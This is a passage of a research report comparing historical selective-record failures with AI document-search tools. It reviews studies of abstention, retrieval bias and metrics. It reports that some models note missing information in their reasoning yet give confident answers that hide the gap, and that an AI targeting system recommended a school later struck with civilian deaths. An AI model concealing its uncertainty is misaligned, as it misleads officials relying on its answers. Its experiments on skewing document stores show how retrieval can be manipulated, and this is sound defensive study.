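The judges differed on whether the missing records had changed the result in the 1940s. Patel wrote that this "cannot be determined" and that Korematsu did not have to show it. Voorhees thought he had to decide the question and found that the Supreme Court would probably have ruled differently on the order to leave. Schroeder agreed and reached the same conclusion about the curfew. The government's lawyers argued that the justices could already have seen DeWitt's prejudice, because Hirabayashi's brief had quoted a newspaper report of the general saying that citizenship made no difference. This argument has some force, since the justices upheld the conviction anyway. But the quotation came from the defendant, and the general's own official report would have been much harder to dismiss. Two of the dissenters in Korematsu's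 case attacked parts of the government's argument that the first version of the report contradicted or that rested only on DeWitt's word.

### When an AI tool finds nothing

Suppose a welfare official asks an AI search tool whether any tribunal has rejected a method of calculating debts, but the tool's document store contains no tribunal rulings. The tool would be treating the empty search as proof if it answered that no tribunal has rejected the method. Answering that it found no such ruling would be accurate, but the official would have to guess how good the search was. To be useful, the tool would also need to report that the store holds guidance but no rulings.

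The same formula applies, but a ruling can now be missing from the store or missed by the retriever. Say the store holds half of all rulings and the retriever finds 90% of those. A search will then find 45% of existing rulings and miss 55%. If the official starts with odds of 4 to 1 that an adverse ruling exists, an empty search lowers the probability from 80% to 69%. An official who assumes the store is complete will lower it to 29%. Half is a realistic figure, given the gaps found in American legal databases.

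However, a tool may never report that a search found nothing. Unless its designers set a minimum score, the retriever will send the generator the closest passages even if none of them answers the question. The generator then has to detect that they are not enough to answer it.

Joren and colleagues tested this in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They called a set of documents sufficient if a reader could infer the answer to the question from it, and used a language model to sort the models' replies into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Joren's team found that models often answered when the documents were insufficient.

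Later models still have this problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gave leading models some solvable questions and some that lacked information needed for an answer. The models did well on the solvable questions but declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of the others. The questions did not involve searching documents, so the rates for a search tool could be different. More worryingly, a model may recognise in its reasoning that something is missing and still give a definite answer, so an official who reads only the answer would not learn that anything was missing. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, reduced this mismatch between reasoning and answer in two open models but did not remove it.

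Designers can partly address this with a simple instruction. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports a 2026 experiment by Setiawan in which explicitly telling small models to decline worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The newer study's own test of instructions gave a similar result. In a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu, which grades evidence on five levels instead of two, models answered too readily when documents conflicted.

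The guidance a tool searches often covers only part of an official's question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* examines this case. An official may ask how the department calculates a debt and whether the tribunal accepts the method, when the guidance explains only the calculation. The tool should explain the calculation and decline to answer the question about the tribunal. A score that counts each reply as either an answer or a refusal cannot measure whether the tool did both.

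Most of these tests would also accept "I don't know" as a success. The marking instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count a reply as declining if it expresses a lack of knowledge or high uncertainty. An official needs to know more, because "I don't know" could mean either that the tribunal has never considered the method or that nobody put its rulings in the store.

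*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) comes closer to the case of a missing record. It uses language puzzles that a solver could work out from a few examples, then deletes one example so that the puzzle no longer has a definite answer. Because the two versions differ only in that example, a tester can see whether a model notices the loss. A tester could do the same with a benefits question by deleting the ruling that decides it.

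A careful solver could detect the gap that a deletion leaves in the puzzles, but removing a tribunal ruling from a store full of the department's own guidance may leave no such gap. The guidance would still state that the method was lawful, so a reader could infer an answer from it, and the documents would be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

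## What a one-sided document store does to an AI system's answers

A document store can also mislead when it holds records on both sides of a question but more on one side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured how much this shifts an AI system's answers. They began with about 52,000 documents, including short texts on both sides of 42 public controversies, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. They then added up to seven new texts per topic, all arguing for the same side, and asked five questions on each topic, 210 in all.

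Two people checked 252 of the added texts and found that the sources supported every claim and that every text clearly took one side. Seven extra texts per topic made up 18.9% of the topic's arguments on average, but less than 0.6% of the whole store.

A separate AI model marked each answer as supporting the proposition (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the average:

stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) / all answers marked

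The score runs from −1, if every answer opposes, to +1, if every answer supports. A set of 100 answers with 55 in support, 27 neutral and 18 against would score +0.37. Refusals do not count. The score cannot show whether any single answer is fair, because 50 strongly supportive answers and 50 strongly opposed ones would average zero, just as 100 neutral answers would.

Before the additions, answers written by Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.04, close to even. Supporting texts raised the score to +0.12 when they made up 6.4% of a topic's arguments, and to +0.37 at 18.9%. Opposing texts lowered it to −0.33 at 18.9%.

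A modest imbalance was enough to do this. The original texts were almost evenly divided, with about 18 on each side per topic, so adding seven to one side made the ratio about 1.4 to 1. A store would reach the same ratio if it lost about three in ten of the texts on one side. Yang and colleagues did not test removal, which might have a different effect, but a loss of that size would be easy to overlook.

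The retriever then made the imbalance worse. Of the five highest-ranked texts it passed to the generator, an average of 1.7 were added texts when the additions supported the proposition, and 1.4 when they opposed it. The added texts therefore took about a third of the places, although they made up less than a fifth of a topic's arguments.

The test was harsh in that its instructions required the generator to use only these documents, answer in three to five sentences, and never say that the documents were insufficient. A tool that could warn its users might do less harm, although models often answer even when the retriever finds too little.

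### Two for, two against and one neutral

Yang and colleagues' remedy works between the retriever and the generator. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked texts as supporting, opposing or neutral. The software then picks the two highest-ranked supporting texts, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a group has too few texts, the software searches down to rank 50. It fills any remaining places with the next highest-ranked texts, whatever their side. Finally, it adds an instruction telling the generator that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the best evidence on each side.

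The table gives the stance scores at the 18.9% share, for Claude and for the four other generators the researchers tested.

| Generator | Supporting texts added | With remedy | Opposing texts added | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | +0.024 | −0.325 | +0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
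| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

All five generators' answers moved towards the added texts, though Gemma's barely moved when the texts opposed the proposition. The remedy brought every score close to zero. At the smallest share, 6.4%, its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the improvement came from choosing different documents. Telling the generator to be fair does not give it arguments that are missing from its documents, and with that instruction alone, Claude's scores were still +0.26 and −0.29. With the document selection alone, they were +0.15 and +0.04.

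Choosing documents that differ from one another, a common way to avoid repetition in search results, worked less well. Documents can make different arguments and still all support the same side. When the added texts opposed the proposition, this method selected slightly fewer of them than the remedy did, but the answers still leaned further, at −0.15.

The remedy also did no visible harm when nobody had skewed the store. On a five-point scale, a model rated the answers' coverage of the arguments 4.5 with the remedy and 4.0 without it, and their accuracy hardly changed. Two human raters also preferred the coverage with the remedy.

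The weak point was the classifier, which mislabelled at least one of the five texts in roughly a quarter of the questions. One question asked whether people prefer digital voting methods. Two of the selected texts argued for electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled both texts as opposing the machines. The generator therefore received four supporting texts, one neutral text and no opposing ones, with labels that made the selection look balanced.

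### When equal numbers mislead

A fixed quota of documents from each side creates false balance if the evidence is lopsided. The Australian tribunal rejected income averaging in about 79% of the Robodebt cases that the Royal Commission counted. A tool that always chose two rulings from each side would make this look like an even split. Each ruling that accepted averaging would be nearly four times as likely to reach the reader as each ruling that rejected it, so the selection would be a selective record as this report defines the term.

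The number of rulings on each side matters even less after a higher court has settled the question. Once the Federal Court had declared in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, giving equal weight to two older rulings that had accepted averaging would have misled a caseworker.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their method to questions that have no generally accepted answer and have evidence supporting more than one position. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, make a similar point about their tests of political and gender bias. They aim for equal numbers of answers on each side because they wrote the questions to favour neither, and they say other questions need not produce an equal split.

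Matching the proportions in the store is not a safe alternative, because those proportions depend on who filled it. Suppose a store holds 20 pages of a department's guidance and one ruling against the policy. A tool that drew five of the 21 at random would include the ruling only about one time in four. If it reserved one of the five places for the best opposing record, it would include the ruling every time. This is a good reason to search deliberately for the other side, though the tool need not present the two sides as equally strong.

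The remedy therefore suits questions on which informed people disagree about what ought to happen, such as whether schools should use standardised tests. A minister could use it to get the arguments for and against a new work requirement. It is a poor fit for a caseworker asking whether a method of calculating debts is lawful, or a lawyer asking how often a type of appeal succeeds, because the right answers to those questions do not depend on hearing each side equally.

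A quota would have had mixed effects in the 2015 Eritrea case. It would have helped by showing the tribunal's 2011 ruling to a caseworker who otherwise saw only the new note. But it would also have given equal space to the Danish report, after the Danish service had largely dropped the report's conclusions. The caseworker needed to know about the criticism of the report more than they needed an equal number of documents from each side.

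The remedy also depends on the store containing the other side. Yang and colleagues' store always had opposing texts, about 18 per topic on average. If a department's store held no adverse rulings, the software would have nothing to put in the places meant for opposing texts and would fill them with more of the department's guidance. The experiment tested a store that leaned to one side, which is a milder fault than leaving one side out.

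Results on debate topics may also not carry over to case files. The human-written arguments in the store had a median length of 66 words, and most of them plainly took a side. A tribunal ruling may run to many pages and accept part of each side's case, as one of the Robodebt rulings did. A classifier that can misclassify a short text about voting machines would probably make more errors on a ruling like that.

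It is hard to predict whether case files would shift the answers more or less. The generators' training data presumably included a lot about birth control and voting machines, which may limit how far a few documents can shift answers on those topics. It contained nothing about a private ruling on one person's debt, so the retrieved documents could matter more there, but a legal question also leaves less room for opinion. The experiment also used only English, one retriever and one source of debate topics.

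### How the store, the retriever and the generator combine

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the generators' answers took on the bias of the document store. A generator can also have its own bias, which may add to the store's or cancel it. Zhao and colleagues measured the bias of each part of the system separately, using four small open models. The models had to choose between two answers to each question. The political questions paired a liberal answer with a conservative one. The gender questions asked for a notable person in an occupation and offered a man and a woman, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for a philosopher.

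Their score also runs from −1 to +1. Here −1 means always liberal or always male, and +1 means always conservative or always female.

| Part measured | Political score | Gender score |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | 0 | −0.49 |
| Retriever's first choice | −0.12 | −0.80 |
| Llama without documents | −0.72 | −0.07 |
| Llama with five documents | −0.25 | −0.66 |
| Qwen without documents | −0.80 | −0.26 |
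| Qwen with five documents | −0.42 | −0.48 |

With the same software, retrieval reduced bias on the political questions and increased it on the gender questions. On the political questions, the models leaned strongly liberal and the store was balanced, so adding documents pulled both models towards the middle. On the gender questions, the models leaned much less than the store did, and adding documents pushed them towards men.

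The gender figures also show how much a retriever can add to a store's imbalance. A score of −0.49 means that about 75% of the profiles in the store were of men, and −0.80 means that the retriever ranked a man first 90% of the time. The ratio of men to women rose from three to one in the store to nine to one among the top results, a distortion of about three in the formula used earlier, although nobody had removed a document.

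Zhao and colleagues found that a simple sum predicts the outcome fairly well:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L

R is the lean of the answers, and E₁ to E_k are the average leans of the documents in first place, second place and so on. The weights w measure how strongly the generator responds to a document in each place, and L is the generator's own lean. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) earlier found a similar relation for systems that retrieve one document.

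Suppose an invented generator has a lean of −0.3 and gives its single document a weight of 0.6. Over many questions with evenly divided documents, its answers will lean −0.3. To bring them to zero, the documents would have to lean +0.5, with three-quarters of them taking the side opposite the generator's lean. A generator with its own lean may therefore need unbalanced documents to give balanced answers.

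Zhao and colleagues used their fitted formula to choose documents in this way, which usually reduced the lean. With five documents, Llama's political score went from −0.25 to +0.04. The correction could also overshoot. With two documents, Qwen's score went from −0.38 to +0.14. The correction had a greater downside on the gender questions, because the store had fewer relevant profiles of women to choose from. The formula predicted unseen combinations well in 17 of 24 settings and did worst with Gemma, which often refused to answer.

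An institution would have trouble using this method on its own records. The weights differed between models, so the Home Office would have to measure them again if it moved Asylum Policy Search to a new model. It would also need a set of questions for which an equal split is right, and an equal split is not right for most asylum questions.

Documents also made some models less cautious. Mistral refused every gender question when given no documents, but fewer than 1% when given one. From a refusal, the user could at least have learned that the question had no clear answer.

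### What retrievers and generators favour

Retrievers also respond to features that have little to do with which side a document takes, such as its date or style. This does no harm if the feature is equally common on both sides, but often it is more common on one.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven language models from 2023 and 2024 to rank passages by relevance, then added invented publication dates to the passages and asked again. All seven moved passages with newer dates up. On average, the top ten became up to 4.8 years newer, a small shift given that the dates covered 100 years, but one passage moved 95 places. When human judges had rated two passages as equally relevant, changing only the dates reversed a model's choice in up to 25% of pairs on average. The larger models were less affected.

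A newer document is usually the better source for a benefit rate, but in March 2015 a 2011 ruling was a better guide to Eritrea than the Home Office's note, which was the newest British document on the country.

**Machine-written text.** Several earlier studies had found that retrievers rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced this to training. The retriever Contriever ranked the human versions higher on both of their test collections, but ranked the machine-written versions higher on both after further training on MS MARCO, a large standard collection of search questions. Other retrievers had mixed preferences before this training and favoured machine-written text after it.

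If a department drafts its guidance with AI while tribunal members write their own rulings, a retriever trained in this way might rank the guidance higher for its wording alone. The same preference may also help explain why the model-written texts added in Yang and colleagues' experiment took more than their share of places, though the experiment did not test this. Since the preference comes from training, an operator can check for it and choose another retriever.

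**Language.** Systems that search in several languages seem to favour English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, found that this is mostly because the store has more of the needed passages in English. In their test, English Wikipedia had the needed passage for 73% of the questions, and none of the six other languages they compared had it for more than 1.4%. After they corrected for this imbalance, retrievers mainly favoured documents in the language of the question.

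Users may want a search tool to favor documents in the language of their question. *MLAIRE* (2026) reports that when a non-English question came with an English passage, generators answered less accurately and less often in the user's language. But with such a tool, a caseworker who asks in English about Eritrea may see little that Eritreans have written in their own languages. Generators can also favor English documents. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models were generally less accurate in citing the right document when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English.

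*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested generators, not retrievers. The study gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person or place, each attributed to an invented source, and asked which was right. The models generally preferred facts from government sources to those from newspapers, and preferred both to facts from private individuals and social media users. Repeating a fact from a less trusted source could reverse this order, as repeated reports from one informant, Curveball, had made his story look well supported.

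Schuster and colleagues did not include courts among their sources, so their ranking cannot predict whether a model would follow a tribunal ruling or a department's manual. But their experiment suggests the manual would have two advantages. It comes from government, and the department is likely to repeat its position on many pages, whereas a tribunal usually makes its point once. They also trained models in a way that cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the preference for institutional sources.

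Some designers deliberately make search tools favor popular records. Cruz Degante's search tool for Tlaxcala can add a small bonus to procedures that people have looked up in the past year, but 964 of the 1,143 procedures get no bonus because nobody had visited them. The bonus helps most users find what they want, but a similar rule for case law would keep little-known rulings obscure.

### How a one-sided answer gets full marks

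The usual way to check these systems is to measure faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

This is a good test for invented facts, but it checks an answer only against the documents that the system used, so an answer that accurately repeats five one-sided documents scores 100%. Yang and colleagues make this point about RAGAS, a widely used set of measures. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a related problem with citations. The paper's faithfulness score measures only whether the cited source supports the claim, so a system can score highly while citing the wrong sources.

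Suppose there are ten relevant findings on a debt policy, five favourable to the department and five adverse. The store holds all five favourable findings and one adverse one. The retriever returns only the five favourable findings, and the answer states them all correctly.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims that the retrieved text supports | 5 of 5 |
| Retrieved findings that the answer includes | 5 of 5 |
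| Findings in the store that the answer includes | 5 of 6 |
| All relevant findings that the answer includes | 5 of 10 |
| Adverse findings that the answer includes | 0 of 5 |

The first measure is faithfulness. The others measure coverage, the share of facts on a given list that the answer includes, so the result depends on who drew up the list. The asylum pilot asked caseworkers about faithfulness but not coverage.

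Faithfulness and coverage need separate tests. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) compared automatic measures and found that those that worked for coverage did not work for faithfulness, and vice versa. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) found that some answers scored highly on faithfulness but strayed from the perspective the question had asked for. One question asked for a political framework linking US imperialism to mobilisation in the First World War, but the answer added the British dominions as an example and details about the order of events.

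Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured faithfulness and coverage separately in models' explanations of Formula 1 pit stops. Formula 1 publishes detailed timing data, so a program can list every fact a full explanation should include. In Portuguese, the model with the highest faithfulness, 0.89, stated only 46% of the relevant facts and ranked last when the score combined the two measures. In English, the same model had the best coverage, 84%. Its faithfulness was almost the same in both languages, so a tester who looked at that alone would have missed the drop in coverage.

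When Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. An official who types "include everything relevant" should therefore not assume that the answer will be complete.

The models in Santillana's test received all the facts it covered. His measure could therefore detect when a model left out a caveat from a page it had received, but not when a ruling was missing from the store. To detect a missing ruling, a tester needs a list compiled by someone outside the store. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* uses such a list, a set of correct sources chosen in advance. It multiplies faithfulness by the share of those sources that the system cites, so an answer scores well only if both are high. For benefit debts, the list of adverse rulings would have to come from the tribunal.

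## Does the comparison between the historical cases and AI retrieval hold?

A tribunal could give a department a list of its adverse rulings, and the department could test its AI tool against them. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how far the historical cases are a guide to AI tools. The argument that they are has five steps:

1. In the historical cases, decisions followed the records in front of the people deciding.
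2. A record's chance of reaching those people depended on what it said.
3. They could not tell from the records they had that others were missing.
4. An AI tool that searches a document store can have all three features.
5. Institutions should therefore govern what goes into the store, and not only check the answers that come out.

### Decisions that followed the record, and some that did not

Records influenced decisions most clearly when officials applied a policy to many people. The Home Office refused far more Eritreans after its notes changed, and judges with a fuller record reversed most of those refusals.

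The link between selective records and bad decisions is weaker for people who had made up their minds or had a stake in the policy. Bush's advisers may have wanted a war before they saw any briefing. Australia's Human Services department had hundreds of adverse rulings on Robodebt but kept billing people. In the American appeals courts, researchers have found many missing rulings but have not shown that any of them would have changed a later result.

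A missing record therefore does most harm when the reader would have acted on it. Most caseworkers probably would, since they gain little from applying a rule that a tribunal has rejected. Many of the new AI tools are for caseworkers, so the comparison holds fairly well despite this objection.

### The known cases are a selective record

The historical cases are known because something went badly wrong and somebody investigated. A government would not set up a royal commission to study a manual that left out ten unimportant rulings. The cases therefore cannot show how often selective records do no serious harm, just as the list of seven damaged shuttle flights, though accurate, could not show how often a flight came back undamaged.

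Suppose 1,000 public bodies filter their records and the filtering causes a disaster at five of them. If inquiries examine only those five, every inquiry report will describe a disaster, although the true rate is one in 200.

This objection is right about frequency. The cases show that filtering a document store can mislead its users, and how, but not that it probably will. The known cases leave out harmless filtering, but they also leave out failures where nobody found the missing record. Historians might never have learned of General DeWitt's first report if its one surviving copy had burned with the rest. The true rate of harm could therefore be much lower than the known cases suggest, or it could be higher.

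An institution can still decide whether to check its records without knowing the rate, by comparing the cost of checking with the harm it might prevent. Skimming all 13,000 tribunal rulings that Human Services received each year would have taken about four full-time staff, or $600,000 a year if each cost $150,000. In June 2026 the court approved $475 million in compensation. The skimming would pay for itself if it had more than about one chance in 800 each year of preventing a bill of that size. Robodebt was an extreme case, so most departments would need a higher chance, and reading the rulings helps only if somebody acts on them.

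### The school in Minab

Officials plainly acted because of a record's content when they burned DeWitt's report or let every appeal deadline pass. It is harder to say whether content plays any role when a record is simply out of date, and a 2026 strike on an Iranian school is a test case.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American databases listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

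*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays what officials told Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review. Commercial satellite images suggest that a wall separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

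The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database. It also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there, so their age does not fully explain the mistake.

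People disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake. Military staff were using the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps build target lists. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data the military puts into Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. According to Torpey, Palantir has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies.

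Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported a different view less than three weeks after the strike. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the site was probably on a list that analysts had built up over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. The Decoder, by contrast, reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be partly right, since software can recommend a site from an old list. Torpey's account supports this. In it, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for day one.

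The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released them. According to a CNN report published by KEYT, independent investigators' findings reached Central Command in April. An official said the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon meant to withhold them until after the November elections. They were still unreleased on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, according to O'Connor. Until they are released, the public has to rely mainly on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software.

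In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to check that the building was a military target. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

### Whether a stale record is a selective one

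An outdated entry is not in itself selective. The entry for Minab was presumably right when somebody wrote it. The system held up the analyst's note, but it would also have held up a note confirming that the site was military. A database that is slow to update should also make mistakes in both directions, listing some schools as bases and some bases as schools.

The mistakes become one-sided when somebody draws up a target list. If a database has 1,000 military entries, 20 of which are now civilian sites, and 9,000 civilian entries, 20 of which are now military, the errors balance. But a list of the military entries contains all 20 of the wrongly listed civilian sites and none of the military sites listed as civilian, so every error on it puts civilians at risk. At Minab, the people choosing targets saw the entry that supported a strike but apparently not the note, the website or the map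 listing that counted against it. The records they saw were therefore selective, even though the cause was neglect.

An operator who checked the database only for political or institutional balance would have found nothing wrong with it. A search outside the database would have been more likely to reveal the problem. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review.

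The software's speed also mattered. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security, argues that AI in targeting magnifies old sources of error because bad data can do harm faster and on a larger scale. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for extra confirmation. The Defense Department had also cut its civilian harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Torpey reports that none of them reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. A slower process with more reviewers might have caught the mistake, though earlier reviews had missed it without that time pressure.

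### Whether users look for what is missing

In some of the historical cases, readers could have discovered that the records were selective. For example, most of the evidence against the Home Office's Eritrea notes was public. AI search tools can make selection easier to notice because they usually link to their sources. An official who sees five links, all to the department's own guidance, has reason to suspect that the tool holds no court rulings.

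The clue helps only people who look at the links, and few seem to. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 people in the United States. They clicked on a source cited in one of Google's AI-written summaries in only about 1% of visits to those summaries. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people checked references more often, but still not much. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Participants were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

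Links may also make an answer seem more complete than it is. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people who saw source indicators together with wording matched to the system's confidence were the most likely to judge that they had enough information. In the paper's interviews, people valued sources as evidence they could inspect, but some said that clicking through felt like too much effort.

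Even someone who clicked every link would have to search elsewhere to find a missing ruling. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot and could also consult other sources. The largest group, 82 people, consulted outside sources for all six questions, and the next largest, 63 people, for none. This suggests that checking depends mostly on personal habit, so an institution cannot count on every official to do it.

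None of these studies observed caseworkers at work. An official who signs a decision on an asylum claim has more reason to check a source than someone looking up a recipe, but also has other cases waiting. People skipped checks long before AI, as most senators did when they voted on Iraq without reading past the summary of the classified estimate. The studies support a more modest claim than the one in the argument, namely that users of AI tools could often notice a one-sided set of sources but usually won't.

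### What changes when everyone uses the same tool

If caseworkers research separately, one of them may find a ruling that the others missed. If they all use one tool and its document store lacks the ruling, none of them will find it there. But a tool that has the ruling can show it to all of them.

If 50 caseworkers each have a 10% chance of finding an adverse ruling in their own research, five will find it on average, and the chance that nobody does is 0.9^50, or about 1 in 200. If they all use one tool that has a 50% chance of holding the ruling and always retrieves it if it is there, the tool will return the ruling to all 50 or to none, with equal probability.

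| | Average number who see the ruling | Chance that nobody sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Each searches separately | 5 of 50 | 1 in 200 |
| All use one tool | 25 of 50 | 1 in 2 |

The tool is five times better on average, but complete failure is about 100 times more likely with it. The chance of complete failure matters more than the average if one person who finds the ruling can warn the rest, and less if people don't share what they find. Real caseworkers also have habits and sources in common, so their searches would fail together more often than in the table.

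The strength of this objection to AI depends on what the tool replaces. The Home Office gave all its caseworkers the same Eritrea notes in 2015, so a tool that searches such notes adds little uniformity, whereas one that replaces a law clerk's own reading of the case law adds much more.

### Reading every ruling

Elizabeth Bundy said that her staff in Australia could not read all the tribunal's rulings. A language model could read them all and list every one that rejected income averaging. It could also have found the Robodebt cases that staff later had to pick out by hand. This is the best argument for AI in the comparison, because officials could no longer use the partly true excuse that staff cannot read every ruling.

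Most of the search tools public bodies now use do not work this way, because they pass only a few passages to the generator. The Royal Commission counted 431 rulings against averaging, and a tool that passed on five passages could show at most five of them, or about 1%. An official would learn that the tribunal had sometimes rejected averaging, but not that it had done so in about four cases out of five. To find that proportion, the department would have to run a model over every ruling and count the results.

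Even a complete count might not have been enough in Australia. Officials there kept legal objections out of a Cabinet proposal, and they could have withheld a list of 431 rulings too. But the Ombudsman or a court could have asked for a list far more easily than for 431 scattered letters, and officials could not have said that nobody had time to read it.

Software can also keep a log of what each official asked and what came back. Nobody can say which pages of the Eritrea notes a caseworker read in April 2015. With a log, inspectors who found a fault in a note could find the cases where the tool had used it, including those of people who never appealed. The log would not list records that were never in the store, so inspectors would still have to learn about those from somebody else.

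### Filters worth keeping

A curated store can be much better than the open web, where a tool may answer from an abandoned page or an invented story. Someone has to select what the tool may search, and removing that selection can also do harm. Before the Iraq war, Curveball's reports reached senior officials although nobody had properly checked them. The designers of the search tool for public defenders also had a good reason to leave out most case law.

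This is an objection to putting everything into the store, which the argument does not require. Governing a store can mean removing more documents, as long as the reason for removing them applies equally to both sides. For example, it is sensible to exclude reports whose publisher has dropped their conclusions. If the Home Office had applied this rule in 2015, it would have removed the Danish report and kept the tribunal's ruling in MO.

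A good store also cannot replace checks on the answers, because a retriever can add its own imbalance, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' test of gender bias. A department could balance its store carefully and still give its staff a one-sided set of documents, and it would find out only by looking at what the tool retrieved.

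## Rules that show what has been left out

After the Iraq war and Robodebt, governments adopted rules that make it harder to leave out a doubt or an adverse ruling without anyone noticing. Most of these rules have a close equivalent for a department that runs a document store, although they were not written with AI search tools in mind.

### Sourcing and dissent in American intelligence reports

In 2004 Congress created the post of director of national intelligence and made the director responsible for telling policymakers where analysts' judgments differ. In 2007 the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206, which sets rules for citing sources. It revised both in 2015.

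Under Directive 203, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports. They also use probability words with fixed meanings, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. Under Directive 206, analysts cite the reports behind their claims. The directives also encourage a source summary statement, which briefly describes the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and identifies the most important sources. An honest source summary in the 2002 estimate on Iraq would have shown that nearly all the evidence for mobile laboratories came from one man.

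Intelligence agencies now publish some of their disagreements. In the public assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, released in January 2017, the CIA and FBI had high confidence in one judgment, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence in it.

Checking whether reports meet the standards is harder. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people graded 64 reports on invented problems against the criteria in Directive 203. Individual graders were unreliable, and the paper recommends using at least three for each report. A missing citation is much easier to spot than an unfair description of a source, so a rule for document stores should require things that an outsider can check.

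The directives also apply only to the intelligence agencies. Feith's staff worked for a policy office, so neither directive would have stopped them from briefing the White House without the analysts' objections.

### Outside review of country notes

The Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has a legal duty to review the Home Office's country information, with help from the advisory group that criticised the Eritrea notes. The group's reviewers compare a note with other evidence about the country.

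On Eritrea, the group objected more than a year before the Upper Tribunal ruled, but it could only recommend changes. Reviewers can also check only some of the notes, so a bad one may stay in use for a long time before anyone outside the department checks it.

### Legal advice and tribunal rulings after Robodebt

Four of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal directly with legal advice and rulings that officials did not see. The table gives their official status from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024). Services Australia is the new name of the Department of Human Services.

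| Recommendation | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 15.2 | Attach any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new law to the version that goes to other agencies and ministers | Accepted in principle, implemented |
| 20.1 | Services Australia identifies tribunal cases that raise significant legal and policy issues and alerts senior officers | Accepted, ongoing |
| 20.3 | Social Services identifies all significant rulings and alerts its secretary | Accepted, implemented |
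| 20.4 | The new tribunal publishes first-tier social security rulings that matter for law or policy | Accepted, implemented |

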